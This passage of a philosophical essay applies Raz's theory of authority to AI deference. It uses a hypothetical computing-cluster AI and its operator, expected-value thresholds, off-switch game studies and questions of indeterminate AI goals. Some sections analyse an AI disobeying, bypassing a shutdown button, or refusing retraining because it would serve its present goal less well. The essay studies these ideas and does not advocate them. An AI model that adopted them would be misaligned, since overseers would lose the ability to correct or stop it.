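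If the AI acts alone, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If it defers, it gains 10 when deletion is right and she approves it, and loses 20 when deletion is wrong and she approves it, so the expected value is 8(1 − e) − 4e = 8 − 12e. This is more than 4 when her error rate e is below 1/3. The AI should therefore defer even if she is wrong almost one time in three, which is more often than the AI would be if it always deleted. Her mistakes do less harm on average, because most of them prevent a gain of 10, while all of the AI's cause a loss of 20.

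For the general case, let p be the probability that the act is good, g the gain if it is and l the loss if it isn't. Write G for pg, the expected gain, and L for (1 − p)l, the expected loss. Acting is worth G − L, doing nothing is worth 0, and deferring is worth (1 − e)G − eL, which equals G − e(G + L). Deferring is therefore better than acting if e is below L/(G + L), and better than doing nothing if e is below G/(G + L). It is better than both if and only if

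e < min(G, L) / (G + L).

The threshold is at most one half, which it reaches only when the expected gain and loss are equal and the AI's judgment therefore favors neither option. It falls quickly as the AI's judgment improves. In the table, the gain is fixed at 10 and the loss at 20.

| Probability that deletion is right | Value of acting alone | Value of deferring to an infallible operator | Deferring wins if her error rate is below |
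|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 0.90 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 0.98 | 9.4 | 9.8 | 3.9% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2.0% |

Operators also differ in how often they make each kind of mistake. If an operator vetoes good acts with probability v and approves bad ones with probability b, deferring is better than acting when vG < (1 − b)L, that is, when the gains she prevents by mistake are smaller than the losses she averts. In the original case, G is 8 and L is 4, so acting without deferring yields a net gain of 4. Deferring to an operator who catches every bad deletion but vetoes half of the good ones also yields 4. Deferring to one who approves every good deletion but misses half of the bad ones yields 6, so she is worth deferring to.

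So far the AI has worked out whether to defer separately for each act, but for Raz an authority covers a whole range of matters. Suppose that the AI has a 0.8 probability of being right in half of its deletions and 0.98 in the other half, and that the operator errs 10 per cent of the time. If the AI always defers, it gets 6.8 in the first half and 8.78 in the second, an average of 7.79, compared with 6.7 if it always acts alone. The normal justification thesis therefore favours the operator's authority over deletions as a whole, even though the AI would do better alone in the second half.

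An AI that deferred only in the uncertain half would do better still, averaging 8.1. But it would have to know which half it was in. If it felt 98 per cent sure of every deletion, it would always act alone and average 6.7, which is worse than always deferring. Raz's test depends on how well the AI's judgment actually performs, and the AI's confidence is only evidence of that. The case for excluding the AI's own view of each deletion is strongest where its confidence is a poor guide to its performance.

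### Learning from orders

Hadfield-Menell's group soon studied a case that Raz's comparison leaves out, in which someone learns from an order instead of simply obeying or ignoring it. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) considers a human who gives a robot an order at every step. She knows her own preferences and the robot doesn't, but her orders sometimes don't serve them. One robot obeys every order. Another uses all her orders so far to estimate her preferences, then does whatever is best on that estimate, even if she has just ordered something else.

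They prove that the ideal robot of this second type never does worse on average than the blindly obedient one, and that it obeys every order if and only if she is perfectly rational. They call the difference in reward the autonomy advantage, which the robot can have only if it sometimes disobeys. As it learns what she wants, its obedience declines until it follows only the orders that are best. The more erratic she is, the larger the advantage eventually becomes, though it takes longer to develop because erratic orders are poor evidence of what she wants.

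This is a serious objection to preemption. Raz requires only that the authority be better than the subject. But if the subject can combine the authority's orders with everything else it knows, blind obedience to an imperfect authority is never the best policy. The proof assumes, however, that the robot has the right model of what the person giving the orders might want and of how she makes mistakes.

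Milli and colleagues then dropped that assumption. In their simulations, the human's preferences depended on ten features of each act. A robot whose model left out some of these features obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. Suppose the cluster AI's model of the laboratory leaves out noise, and the operator keeps stopping loud jobs because someone is recording in the next room. Her orders will seem random to the AI, and it will learn to discount them. A robot whose model included irrelevant extra features obeyed more than it would have with the right model, but still did better than a blindly obedient robot.

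They also suggest a way for the robot to notice that it is missing something. It obeys the first few orders regardless (ten, in the simulation) and checks whether an estimate of her preferences based on each order alone would have led it to do what she ordered. If it often would not have, the robot's model probably can't account for her orders, and it should go on obeying. The test works for robots that use maximum likelihood, a common method of estimation that picks the preferences that would make her orders most probable. The paper concludes that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that in the meantime their designers should err on the side of obedience.

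Carey (2017) argues in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that a fault in an AI's reward function can remove its incentive to obey altogether. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the family of models that includes the off-switch game. In the main example, a safe option is worth 1, and a risky option is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The human knows which, and her orders are meant to inform the AI. But with probability 0.1, a programmer has made a sign error, and the AI thinks the risky option is worth either 2 or 54. Because both values exceed 1, it takes the risky option whatever she says. In 5 per cent of cases this loses 50, an expected loss of 2.5. She has no strategy that can make up for this, since nothing in the game is actually worth more than 2.

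Adding an off switch doesn't help. The faulty AI will ignore an order to shut down, because shutting down is worth 0 and it expects to gain at least 2 by continuing. In the notation above, this AI takes L to be 0, so the threshold for e is also 0. Even if it regards the human as infallible about her own preferences, it expects to gain nothing by deferring.

Carey then supposes that programmers hard-code the AI to shut down on command. The human can now order the safe option and press the button if the AI takes the risky one, which gives an expected value of 0.9. But if the AI knows of another way to reach the same outcome without passing through a state in which the button works, a faulty AI will take it. The burn-in test doesn't solve this either. An AI that can't distinguish shutting down from another act may predict the human's choices perfectly and still carry out the wrong act every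 time.

Carey recommends a small shutdown module that is simple enough for people to verify, works even when the rest of the system is badly wrong, and gives the system no incentive to remove it. Deference would then no longer depend on the AI working out that deferring is best. That calculation is only as good as the model the AI uses, and people most need an off switch when that model is wrong.

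Later work has refined the game without removing this difficulty. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human signals her preferences to the robot, which estimates them with a learned model. If she is boundedly rational, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences, so a learned model that gives estimates with no uncertainty is dangerous. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the game to players who don't see the whole situation. The cluster's operator is usually in this position. If the AI has read logs that she hasn't, she may be perfectly rational about what she knows and still often give the wrong answer.

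All of these agents calculate expected values from explicit probabilities, which current language models are not built to do. The results describe what an ideal reasoner would have reason to do, so they are closer to Raz's theory than to a prediction about any particular system.

### When the AI knows better

The table above implies that, on Raz's account, an operator's authority over an AI shrinks as the AI improves. When the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, an operator who errs in a quarter of cases is well worth obeying. When it is right 98 per cent of the time, she must err in fewer than 1 case in 25 to be worth obeying. This is uncomfortable because developers would most like to keep the more capable AIs under control.

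The comparison can also favour the AI. Suppose the AI is now right about 95 scheduling decisions in 100 and the operator about 80. They still disagree 23 times, but now the AI is right in 19 of them. The normal justification thesis applies regardless of who built whom. If the operator would conform better to her reasons by following the AI's directives than by following her own judgment, she has the same case for deferring to the AI as the AI had earlier for deferring to her.

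How far this goes depends partly on the stakes. At a probability of 0.98, the threshold was 3.9 per cent because a wrong deletion lost only 20. If it would lose 245, perhaps because the files are the only copy of a clinical trial, L rises from 0.4 to 4.9 and the threshold goes back to one third. So a highly reliable AI can still have good reason to defer on the rare act that could be disastrous. (If the loss is so great that the AI would do nothing if left to itself, the threshold falls again. She must then be very unlikely to approve the act by mistake.)

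It also depends on what the AI has become better at. Learning to predict disk failures doesn't teach an AI which results the laboratory cares about, and the operator may remain the better judge of that for a long time. Since authority is piecemeal, each could have authority over the other on different matters. But the operator's advantage may not last even on what the laboratory cares about. The learning robot in *Should Robots be Obedient?* starts out knowing nothing about the human's preferences and eventually satisfies them better than it would by following her orders.

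The independence condition applies less equally to the operator and the AI. On some matters, it is more important that the operator decide for herself than that she decide well. Even if the AI could plan her career more successfully than she can, it wouldn't follow that it has authority over her career. If the AI has no such reason to decide for itself, the condition limits its authority over people without limiting theirs over it. But this limit covers only matters like careers and marriages, and not scheduling, where the operator has no special reason to decide for herself.

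Some philosophers argue that knowing better than other people what they should do doesn't by itself give anyone the right to tell them to do it. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, cites David Estlund, who calls the step from competence to authority the "expert/boss fallacy". If this is a fallacy, being better at scheduling doesn't give the AI authority over the operator. But her authority over the AI can't then rest on her being better at it either, so anyone who uses this argument to deny the AI authority over her needs some other basis for the AI's deference.

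Rost adds that Raz's account doesn't require subjects to understand an authority's reasoning but does assume they can assess its track record, and that this would be difficult with an AI far more capable than people. This difficulty bears on Raz's knowability condition, which requires that subjects be able to know that an authority is legitimate. Placani (2021) doubts that they can know this even in ordinary cases.

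### Deferring to an AI's beliefs

People can also defer to an AI about what is true while still deciding for themselves what to do. Linda Zagzebski modeled her account of authority over belief on Raz's. As McMyler reports it, the fact that an authority believes something is a reason for me to believe it that preempts my other reasons. This authority is justified for me if I conscientiously judge that believing what the authority believes is more likely to give me a belief that survives my own reflection than working it out myself. For example, if I'm unsure where a lecture is and follow people I know are going to it, I take their belief about where it is as authoritative.

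McMyler doubts that this is authority. I might copy my neighbour's gardening because she is better at it, but I'm not obeying her, since she hasn't told me to do anything. Exercising authority means doing something that people normally do to give others a reason, such as giving an order, and nobody holds a belief for that purpose. Telling someone something is more like giving an order, and McMyler accepts that expert testimony may count as authority, though he finds it hard to see how a reason for belief could exclude other reasons. On this view, an operator who acts on the AI's internal risk scores is using an instrument. The AI could be an authority for her only when it tells her something, such as that a disk is about to fail.

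Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks whether people should let an AI's verdicts replace their own reasons for belief (preemption). According to the track-record argument for preemption, if a system is reliably better than you are, any compromise between its view and yours will probably be less accurate than its view alone. Lange accepts that some AI systems could be epistemic authorities, since they could be in a better position to know, but rejects preemption for three reasons.

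An expert may have missed something that the layperson knows. With an AI, its record of success may lead people to assume that it has already taken their information into account. Preemption can also trap people with a bad authority, because they have set aside the judgments they would need to find it out. Lange thinks this is worse with an AI, which may shape what its users see and doesn't show hesitation or self-doubt as a person might. And someone who preempts gives up her own grounds for a belief and may get none in return. A doctor who adopts an AI's diagnosis may have no idea which features of the scan led to it. (A language model that writes out its reasons does better in this respect than an image classifier, though the reasons it writes may not be what produced its answer.)

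Lange therefore proposes that users treat an AI's output as a weighty reason to be combined with their own. They should defer unless the question lies outside the system's validated domain, the system shows bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or they have evidence that the system plausibly did not consider. Lange thinks that few current systems meet the standard for such deference, and that narrow medical imaging systems with rigorous clinical validation come closest.

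This is closer to Raz's view than it sounds. A user who defers unless one of four conditions holds treats the AI's output as settling the matter within limits, rather than weighing it against her own view of the scan each time, and Raz's authorities also have limits. The disagreement is about how wide the exceptions should be, and the exception for new evidence is very wide. If the cluster AI applied it to the operator, it could refuse almost any order, since it has nearly always read some log that she hasn't. A better rule would be for the AI to tell her what it has found and wait for her answer, as the off-switch game allows.

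Telling her also changes her error rate, which may preserve some of her authority over a very capable AI. For the deletions that are right with probability 0.98, acting alone is worth 9.4. Suppose she reads the AI's report and normally accepts it, but sometimes knows something the AI doesn't, such as that a colleague is coming back for the files. If she wrongly vetoes 1 per cent of good deletions and catches half of the bad ones, deferring to her is worth about 9.5. She adds this value without being better at the job than the AI, because she makes different mistakes and rarely vetoes a good deletion. If she came to trust the AI so much that she approved everything, deferring to her would be worth 9.4, the same as acting alone.

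## Whether there is a determinate fact about the principal's competence

Every comparison so far between the operator and the AI has assumed a standard of success. She can be right about 95 scheduling decisions in 100, and the AI about 80, only if there are facts about which decisions are right. On Raz's account, the AI's baseline reasons supply that standard. If those reasons come from goals that nothing settles, there may be no such figures. This suggests an argument against the hope that deference could be neutral about an AI's goals:

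1. A directive binds the AI only if the principal has legitimate authority over it.
2. On Raz's account, the principal has legitimate authority only if the AI would conform better to its baseline reasons by following her directives than by following its own judgment.
3. That comparison has a truth value only if the baseline reasons are determinate.
4. If the baseline reasons come from indeterminate goals, the comparison may have no truth value.
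5. So whether directives bind the AI depends on its goals, and deference is not neutral about them.

The argument concerns whether the AI has a reason to obey. Developers might train it to obey even if it has none, but they would then lose Raz's justification for excluding the AI's own assessment of an order, which was that the AI does better by following the order. Some philosophers would reject premise 2. For instance, Darwall holds in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011) that doing better by obeying is the wrong kind of reason for authority.

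Anyone who accepts Raz's account has to examine premises 3 and 4. Premise 4 is conditional, so it matters where an AI's baseline reasons come from. They might be objective moral reasons, or they might come from the principal's interests or the AI's own goals. The AI might also have no baseline reasons.

### Objective moral reasons

Raz himself would not look to the AI's goals. As Kirby explains, he is a realist about reasons: he thinks someone can have a reason whether or not she believes she does. He also thinks that all reasons for action derive from what is valuable. Himma's *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right* similarly takes Raz's "right reasons" to apply to a person objectively, even if she is unaware of them.

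On this view, premise 4 doesn't apply to the cluster AI. If the laboratory's research is worth doing, the AI has reason to advance it and no reason to finish a simulation whose results nobody needs, whatever goal its training produced. The operator has authority over the AI if following her instructions leads it to do more of what is worthwhile.

Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, want AI systems to respond to reasons of this kind. They argue that a machine that finds efficient means to pointless ends is not really intelligent, however well it satisfies human preferences. One can doubt this claim about intelligence and still accept that nobody has a reason to pursue pointless ends. But Raz's test requires only that there be facts about what the AI has reason to do, whereas Wright and Sparks want the AI to work out for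 itself which ends are good. An AI that did this for every order would be using the judgment that deference is supposed to replace.

Realism about reasons also doesn't guarantee that every comparison has an answer. A realist about colour can accept that some shades are neither determinately blue nor determinately green. And Raz thinks people acquire further reasons by taking on projects and commitments. If an AI can acquire reasons in the same way, and it is indeterminate which projects it has, some of its objective reasons will be indeterminate too.

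The greater problem is practical. To judge whether the operator meets this standard, a developer needs a view about what is valuable, and developers disagree about that. Steingrüber and Baum (2025) argue that uncertainty about which norms are right, and about how to establish this, leaves a gap in the justification of any choice of values for an AI. They discuss whether a democratic procedure could fill the gap. Under this standard, deference would let developers avoid settling the AI's goals, but they would still have to take a position on morality, which they had also hoped to avoid.

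### The principal's interests

In the off-switch game, the robot's reasons are, by stipulation, the human's preferences. Wright and Sparks trace this approach to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who objects to giving machines fixed objectives because people can't specify them precisely enough. King Midas had the same problem when he asked that everything he touched turn to gold. Russell proposes that a machine should pursue people's objectives while remaining uncertain about what they are.

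With this baseline, whether the AI does better by obeying depends on facts about the operator, so it doesn't matter if the AI's own goal is indeterminate. But one then has to explain why the operator's interests give the AI reasons. Raz's theory allows this, since a soldier's reasons can concern other people's safety. Still, a soldier presumably has a duty to protect people even without a commander, and it is less obvious that anyone has a duty to satisfy an operator's preferences about a computing cluster. Perhaps the AI's reasons come from the laboratory's interests, and the operator's interests matter because of her job.

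The operator's interests can also conflict with her orders. If she is exhausted and orders the AI to stop a simulation she will need tomorrow, her interests favour finishing it. This baseline therefore supports her authority only to the extent that she judges her own interests well. Wright and Sparks point out that what people want is not always good. If she wanted the climate results deleted because they contradict her own paper, an AI with this baseline would have a reason to delete them.

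Her preferences are not fully determinate either. She may never have considered whether the cluster should favour many small jobs or a few large ones, and her answer might depend on how someone put the question. In that case her goals, instead of the AI's, are indeterminate, and premise 4 would apply to them. Her goals would probably be indeterminate on fewer matters than the AI's, because her needs and career limit what she could plausibly want.

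### The AI's own goals

Some philosophers think that all of an agent's reasons depend on its own goals. On that view, the AI's goals are the obvious baseline, and premise 4 applies most strongly here.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains why it is hard to attribute goals to a language model. We normally explain an action by a belief and a desire. We can assume that a dog wants food, so its behaviour around an unattended dinner shows what it believes. We don't independently know a language model's beliefs or its desires. Suppose the cluster AI lets a useless simulation run. It may care about finishing jobs and know that nobody needs the results, or it may care about research and wrongly believe that somebody does. The paper adds that several attributions might predict the same behaviour in every situation we care about, and that there may be no "ground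 truth" about which is correct.

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) reports a more general claim from Daniel Dennett's theory of the intentional stance, the practice of predicting a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. On that theory, roughly, there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent, only a question of how well we can model it as one. Some descriptions are still better than others. Someone who models the cluster AI as trying to destroy the climate data, for example, will predict its behaviour badly. The theory may leave a few goals that fit about equally well, but that is much less indeterminate than if every goal fitted.

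A determinate goal wouldn't necessarily help. If the AI's goal is definitely to finish as many jobs as possible, and the operator often stops jobs that have lost their scientific point, the AI conforms better to that goal by ignoring her. If that goal is the baseline for judging her authority, she loses authority over ordinary work when training has gone wrong.

Orders to retrain the AI are worse still, because the AI would usually serve its present goal less well afterwards. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats human override as a hindrance to any agent that takes its goal as settled, whatever the goal is. In the off-switch game, override is useful to the robot because the robot is uncertain about its objective. An indeterminate goal doesn't make override useful in this way, because indeterminacy is not a kind of uncertainty. Even if no fact settles which of two goals an AI has, the AI may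 act with complete confidence every time, and it would then see nothing to learn from being overruled.

### No baseline at all

One could also give the AI no goal except deference, as Potham and Harms propose with their agent that cares only about its principal's control. An operator satisfies Raz's normal justification thesis if the AI would conform better to the reasons it has apart from her directives by following her than by ignoring her. This AI has no such reasons, so she doesn't satisfy the thesis. Raz's theory therefore wouldn't explain why the AI should obey her, even if it obeyed her perfectly.

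Potham and Harms could answer that the principal's control is itself a baseline reason, which the AI has before she orders anything. The AI would then usually conform better to its baseline reasons by following her directives, so she would have authority in Raz's sense. But this brings back a determinate goal that developers have to instil by training. Rost similarly argues that if a very capable agent accepts correction because it values accepting constraints, then giving it that value was already the alignment problem. Rost also suggests that an agent might come to endorse corrigibility by its own reasoning, because human trust helps institutions to work well. But that agent does have baseline reasons, and whether they favour obedience depends on what they are.

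### Incommensurable values and right reason

Raz's realism is the most direct way to reject premise 4, but it has gaps. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, illustrates two of them with a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. A member who doesn't care about water toys loses nothing by letting the board decide, but another may care a great deal, and deciding such things for herself may be an important exercise of her autonomy. Raz's independence condition then requires comparing the value of conforming better to reason with the value of deciding for herself.

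Placani worries that these values may be incommensurable, meaning that neither is greater and they are not equal. If they were exactly equal, a slight improvement in the board's judgment would give it authority over her, but if they are incommensurable, that improvement may not settle whether the board has authority.

Raz replies that the objection wrongly assumes that the reasons for deciding independently have nothing to do with the reasons for getting things right. Placani answers that two concerns can be connected and still be hard to compare. That seems correct. Raz also concedes that the cases for conformity and for independence may often be incommensurate, so that "whether one is then subject to authority is undetermined". He calls this result uncomfortable.

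Raz can limit the indeterminacy, because authority is piecemeal. The board may determinately have authority over where boats moor even if it is indeterminate whether it has authority over water toys. He can also argue that if an AI has no reason to decide for itself, there is no second value to compare, so this form of incommensurability can't arise.

A similar problem can arise within the baseline reasons. Suppose that following the operator serves the laboratory's clinical trials better, while following the AI's own judgment serves its climate research better. If there is no precise exchange rate between curing patients and understanding the climate, there may be no fact about which policy conforms better to reason overall. It would then be indeterminate whether the operator satisfies the normal justification thesis, even if the AI has no claim to independence.

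Placani also complains that Raz never fully explains "right reason", the standard by which he judges authorities. He comes closest when he equates it with what is best, but people with different values and traditions have different conceptions of what is best. Raz doesn't say in detail how an authority discovers its subjects' reasons or how it should weigh them, and a subject might weigh them differently and change her mind over time. Placani concludes that subjects may be unable to tell whether an authority helps them conform to right reason.

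A standard that nobody has explained, which Placani calls vague, may still be determinate. People could tell that fire is hotter than ice long before anyone could say what temperature is. The standard is indeterminate only if a complete explanation would still leave some comparisons open. Disagreement about what is best doesn't show that it would, since one party may be wrong. Placani's complaint is therefore mainly about what subjects can know, although it might reveal real indeterminacy where the disagreement would survive any amount of further argument.

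Placani considers the reply that only authorities need to understand right reason, because their expertise is the reason to follow them. She objects that a subject should still be able to test whether an authority has delivered what it promised, and to criticise it if it hasn't. A better reply is that people can often make the comparison without agreeing on a standard. If the board's mooring rules prevent collisions, they are an improvement under almost any conception of what is best.

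### Unanimity across interpretations

The same reply works against premise 3. Suppose the facts are compatible with several precise accounts of the AI's baseline reasons. If following the operator does better on every account, it seems true that following her does better, even though no fact makes one account the correct one. If it does better on none, the claim is false, and if it does better on only some, the claim has no truth value. Many philosophers treat vague words this way. For example, a man with no hair is bald wherever one draws the line, even though nobody can name the exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald.

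Suppose the facts are consistent with three interpretations of the cluster AI's goal: to finish as many jobs as possible, to advance the laboratory's research, or to share the processors fairly among users. The operator's directives either tell the AI to stop a particular job or concern design choices, such as whether a long job may interrupt a short one. The table shows invented rates at which the AI would do what each goal recommends if it followed those directives and if it followed its own judgment instead.

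| Interpretation of the AI's goal | Stop orders: directives v own judgment | Design choices: directives v own judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Finish as many jobs as possible | 0.95 v 0.80 | 0.70 v 0.90 |
| Advance the research | 0.90 v 0.85 | 0.75 v 0.60 |
| Share the processors fairly | 0.92 v 0.70 | 0.65 v 0.65 |

The AI does better by following her stop orders on all three interpretations. She may see hardware alarms that it doesn't, and stopping an overheating job saves other jobs. She may also know which results have become useless and who the laboratory has promised processor time to. Her stop orders therefore determinately help the AI conform to its reasons, although nothing settles what those reasons are. How much they help is indeterminate, since the margin is 0.05 on one interpretation and 0.22 on another, but Raz asks only whether following her is better.

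For design choices, by contrast, there is no fact about whether she meets Raz's test, because the answer depends on the AI's goal. If the goal is to finish jobs, the AI does much better alone, because it can simulate the queue and predict how many will finish. If the goal is to advance the research, it does better by following her, because she knows which projects matter. If the goal is fairness, it does equally well either way, which isn't enough for authority.

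If the AI's goal is indeterminate, averaging over the three candidate goals doesn't settle the matter, because the result depends on made-up weights. With equal weights, following her directives on design choices scores 0.70 and the AI's own judgment scores about 0.72. With a weight of 0.6 on research and 0.2 on each of the other two goals, her directives score 0.72 and the AI's own judgment scores 0.67. Averaging would make sense if one of the goals were the AI's real goal and each weight were the probability that a given goal was the real one, but if the goal is indeterminate, there is no fact for those probabilities to be about.

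Using the rates also treats all mistakes as equally serious, which is rarely true. One can replace the rates with expected values, as in the off-switch game. This doesn't require comparing value across interpretations, because one compares expected values within each interpretation and only needs to know which is higher.

Premise 3 is therefore false as it stands. The comparison can have a truth value even when the baseline reasons are indeterminate, as long as the result is the same under every admissible interpretation. This makes deference neutral among the three goals when the operator orders a job stopped. But it isn't neutral among all possible goals, and for design choices it isn't neutral even among those three.

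Since authority is piecemeal, dividing a matter more finely can sometimes give a definite answer. Perhaps, under all three interpretations, the operator does better when a design choice concerns which projects have priority, and the AI does better when it concerns how to allocate memory. The AI would still have to recognise these categories in advance. Some choices will remain unsettled however finely one divides them. A developer could tell the AI to defer on those as well because deferring is not determinately worse, but Raz requires that following directives be better, so the developer would need another justification.

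Unanimity can also count against the operator. Suppose she orders the AI to submit to retraining that will replace its goal. On all three interpretations, this would probably make the AI worse at serving its present goal, so it does better by refusing. When the baseline is the AI's own goals, the unanimity reply may therefore establish the operator's authority to stop a simulation but also rule out her authority to correct the AI. If the baseline is her interests or objective reasons, there is no such general presumption against retraining.

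### Which interpretations are admissible

A single contrary interpretation breaks unanimity, and contrary interpretations are easy to invent. Someone could propose that the AI's goal is to finish jobs until the end of this year and then do the opposite of whatever the operator orders. This fits the AI's record as well as any of the three goals in the table, yet from January, obeying her would serve that goal about as badly as anything could. It is just as easy to invent a goal that makes obedience the right choice from January on every matter, including design. If all such goals are admissible, every comparison is unsettled and premise 4 is fully restored.

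Something must limit which interpretations are admissible, and past behaviour can't do it alone, as Kripke's sceptic showed with addition. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a project that draws on more facts, called computational interpretation. In the 1970s, Donald Davidson and David Lewis had asked how to work out a person's beliefs, desires and meanings from more basic facts about him, which is known as radical interpretation. In computational interpretation, the basic facts are about a computer system, and for a neural network they include its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, together with relevant facts about its environment.

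These facts exclude many bizarre goals. If nothing in the cluster AI's network responds to the date, nothing would make it change sides in January. Developers can also set the clock forward and watch what the AI does. A determined sceptic could say that "responds to the date" is open to interpretation, but this sceptic would also deny that there is a fact about whether a doctor's instructions serve her patient's goals. Few people would conclude that doctors' advice is never determinately better than guesswork, so it is reasonable to assume some limit on interpretation exists, even if philosophers disagree about what it is.

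Simplicity is another possible limit, since "finish jobs" is a simpler goal than "finish jobs until the end of the year, then disobey". But some unwelcome goals are simple too. If the AI worked during training on a cluster where finishing jobs also kept the processors busy, "keep the processors busy" would fit its record and be at least as simple as the goals in the table. A stop order usually leaves processors idle, at least for a while. Suppose that, on this interpretation, following stop orders has a success rate of 0.60 and the AI's own judgment 0.90. If the interpretation is admissible, the operator's authority over stop orders is unsettled as well.

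Developers can't exclude the goal of keeping processors busy just because no sensible agent would care about that for its own sake. When people interpret each other, they can defend a principle of charity, which assumes that other people's aims are mostly intelligible, because they share a biology and a way of life. Developers don't share these with a neural network, so assuming that its goals are sensible would take for granted what they most need to find out.

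The laboratory might appeal instead to its purpose in building the AI. This could be legitimate when the baseline is the principal's interests, since the laboratory's purposes help determine what those interests are. It works less well when the baseline is the AI's own goals. The researchers who trained the video-game agent wanted it to collect the coin, but that didn't make collecting the coin its goal.

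Whatever limit developers use, they need a reason to exclude an interpretation other than that the operator's directives do badly on it. Otherwise unanimity among the remaining interpretations is guaranteed and shows nothing about her competence. To test "keep the processors busy", developers could offer the AI a pointless job that would occupy idle processors, when running it would serve no other plausible goal. If the AI consistently leaves the processors idle, and developers find nothing in its internals that tracks how busy the processors are, they have a good reason to exclude that interpretation. If the AI runs such jobs, the interpretation stays, and it remains unsettled whether the operator has authority over stop orders, measured by the AI's own goals.

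## Whether the AI must judge the principal's competence

Suppose the developers run that test and can exclude the interpretation. The operator is then better than the AI at deciding which jobs to stop, whichever of the remaining goals it has, so on Raz's account her stop orders bind it. The AI may not know this. It has read the logs, she gives no reasons, and her orders look to it much like a trainee's. Its ignorance doesn't matter if her authority depends only on the facts, but if the AI must also know that she is competent, it has to judge her competence.

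### The knowability condition

In his 2006 paper on the service conception, Raz says "the legitimacy of an authority must be knowable to its subjects". His reason is that people follow an authority to conform better to reason, and they can do this reliably only if they have reliable beliefs about who has authority and what that person has ordered. Someone who obeys whoever sounds most confident will sometimes obey the right person, but only by luck. A fact is knowable, in this sense, if an appropriate inquiry would reveal it, and the inquiry should be more thorough when more is at stake. An AI would have to find out more about someone who can order it to delete a clinical trial's data than about someone who can order it to tidy a directory.

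This could mean that the operator has no authority until the AI believes she has it. Kirby finds support for that reading in Raz's claim that people who obey an authority still rely on themselves, because their own judgment led them to recognise it. For this belief, it is enough that the subject would agree, if asked, that the authority meets Raz's other conditions, and that a reasonable inquiry would confirm this.

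On the other reading, the facts are enough to establish authority, whatever the subject believes. Kirby finds this reading in Raz's political essays, where a government that acts on sound principles has authority even over citizens who sincerely reject them. Raz mentions Nazis and religious extremists, who he says are part of the reason everyone else thinks governments have authority.

Kirby argues that Raz can't keep both claims. If the government has authority over the extremist only when he believes it is legitimate, it has none, because he doesn't believe that. If it has authority over him whatever he believes, he can obey only by acting against his own judgment about who has authority, so he isn't relying on himself.

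Raz sometimes suggests, as a compromise, that the extremist need only be able to discover that the government is legitimate. Kirby replies that many disagreements, such as those about abortion or animal rights, have survived long and honest inquiry on all sides. Asking what people of "normal capacities" could discover doesn't help either. If this means average people, the majority may be wrong, and it is unclear why a government with true principles should depend on their opinion. If it means people who would discover the truth, the condition is trivial, since there might be no such people among the subjects. And if Raz means that the extremist could discover it "in principle", he needs to explain what that adds. Suppose Robert Nozick's libertarian theory of justice were true and John Rawls, its best-known opponent, had studied it carefully without being persuaded. Rawls might have accepted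 it if he had started with different beliefs, but Kirby objects that this sense of "could" is so loose that it would cover even a dog.

An AI that has learned the wrong goal is in the extremist's position. It may investigate the operator thoroughly and conclude, by its own standards, that she is incompetent. If her authority depends on the AI agreeing that she is competent, she has no authority over the AI that developers most need to correct. The alternative reading gives up the idea that a subject who obeys is relying on its own judgment. Raz needs that idea to answer Wolff, but losing it matters less here than in politics, because an AI may have no duty of autonomy for his answer to protect.

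An AI can obey the right person reliably, and not just by luck, without believing that she is competent. Kirby observes that fear of punishment can also make people conform reliably, even if they don't believe in anyone's legitimacy. Similarly, developers who know that the operator is competent can use that knowledge to build an AI that reliably obeys her. They do need the knowledge, however. *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy* quotes Fabienne Peter's objection that, if legitimacy rests on the facts alone, a decision might be legitimate although nobody is in a position to judge that it is. Legitimacy of that sort would be no use to developers, because they couldn't tell which orders had it.

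Kirby also considers a way for Raz to keep the belief requirement, by separating authority from the right to use force. A government would have authority only over those who recognise it, but it could justifiably restrain the others, as a private person may restrain someone who is about to do wrong. But it couldn't punish an extremist for breaking the law, because the law never bound him. This matters little for AI, since developers want to stop a dangerous system and have no need to punish it. They could be justified in switching it off even if it had no reason to obey them. But corrigibility requires the AI to cooperate, and the developers' right to restrain it doesn't give it a reason to do so.

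### Believing and accepting

Perhaps the AI could act on the operator's authority without believing that the operator has it. Raz distinguishes believing a proposition from accepting it. To accept a proposition is to act as if it were true because one believes there is good enough reason to do so. A scientist may accept a theory as a basis for research without believing it. Someone may believe a tall ladder is stable but refuse to act on that belief until she has checked, because so much depends on whether she is right.

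Placani uses this distinction to argue against Raz's knowability condition, which requires reliable belief that the authority is legitimate. According to Placani, an authority that satisfies the normal justification thesis gives a subject a reason to act as if it were legitimate, which is a reason for acceptance. It doesn't give her a reason to believe that it is legitimate, because doing better by acting as if something were true is not evidence that it is true.

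The general point is correct, since a student might do better in an exam by acting as if she were confident, and that wouldn't show she was. It is less convincing here because Raz's thesis is about what makes an authority legitimate. On that thesis, an authority is legitimate when its subjects do better by following it and the independence condition is satisfied, so evidence that both conditions hold is evidence that it is legitimate. Placani's gap exists only if doing better by obeying isn't what makes an authority legitimate, and someone who thinks this has already rejected Raz's theory.

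Acceptance is still a useful model for an AI, because developers mostly care whether the AI acts on the operator's orders, and because acceptance can vary with the stakes, as it does with the ladder. The AI might accept the operator's authority immediately when she orders it to pause a job, but wait for a second signature before deleting the only copy of a dataset. The AI would still have to judge her, because accepting her authority means believing there is good enough reason to act as if she had it, and on Raz's account that reason is her competence.

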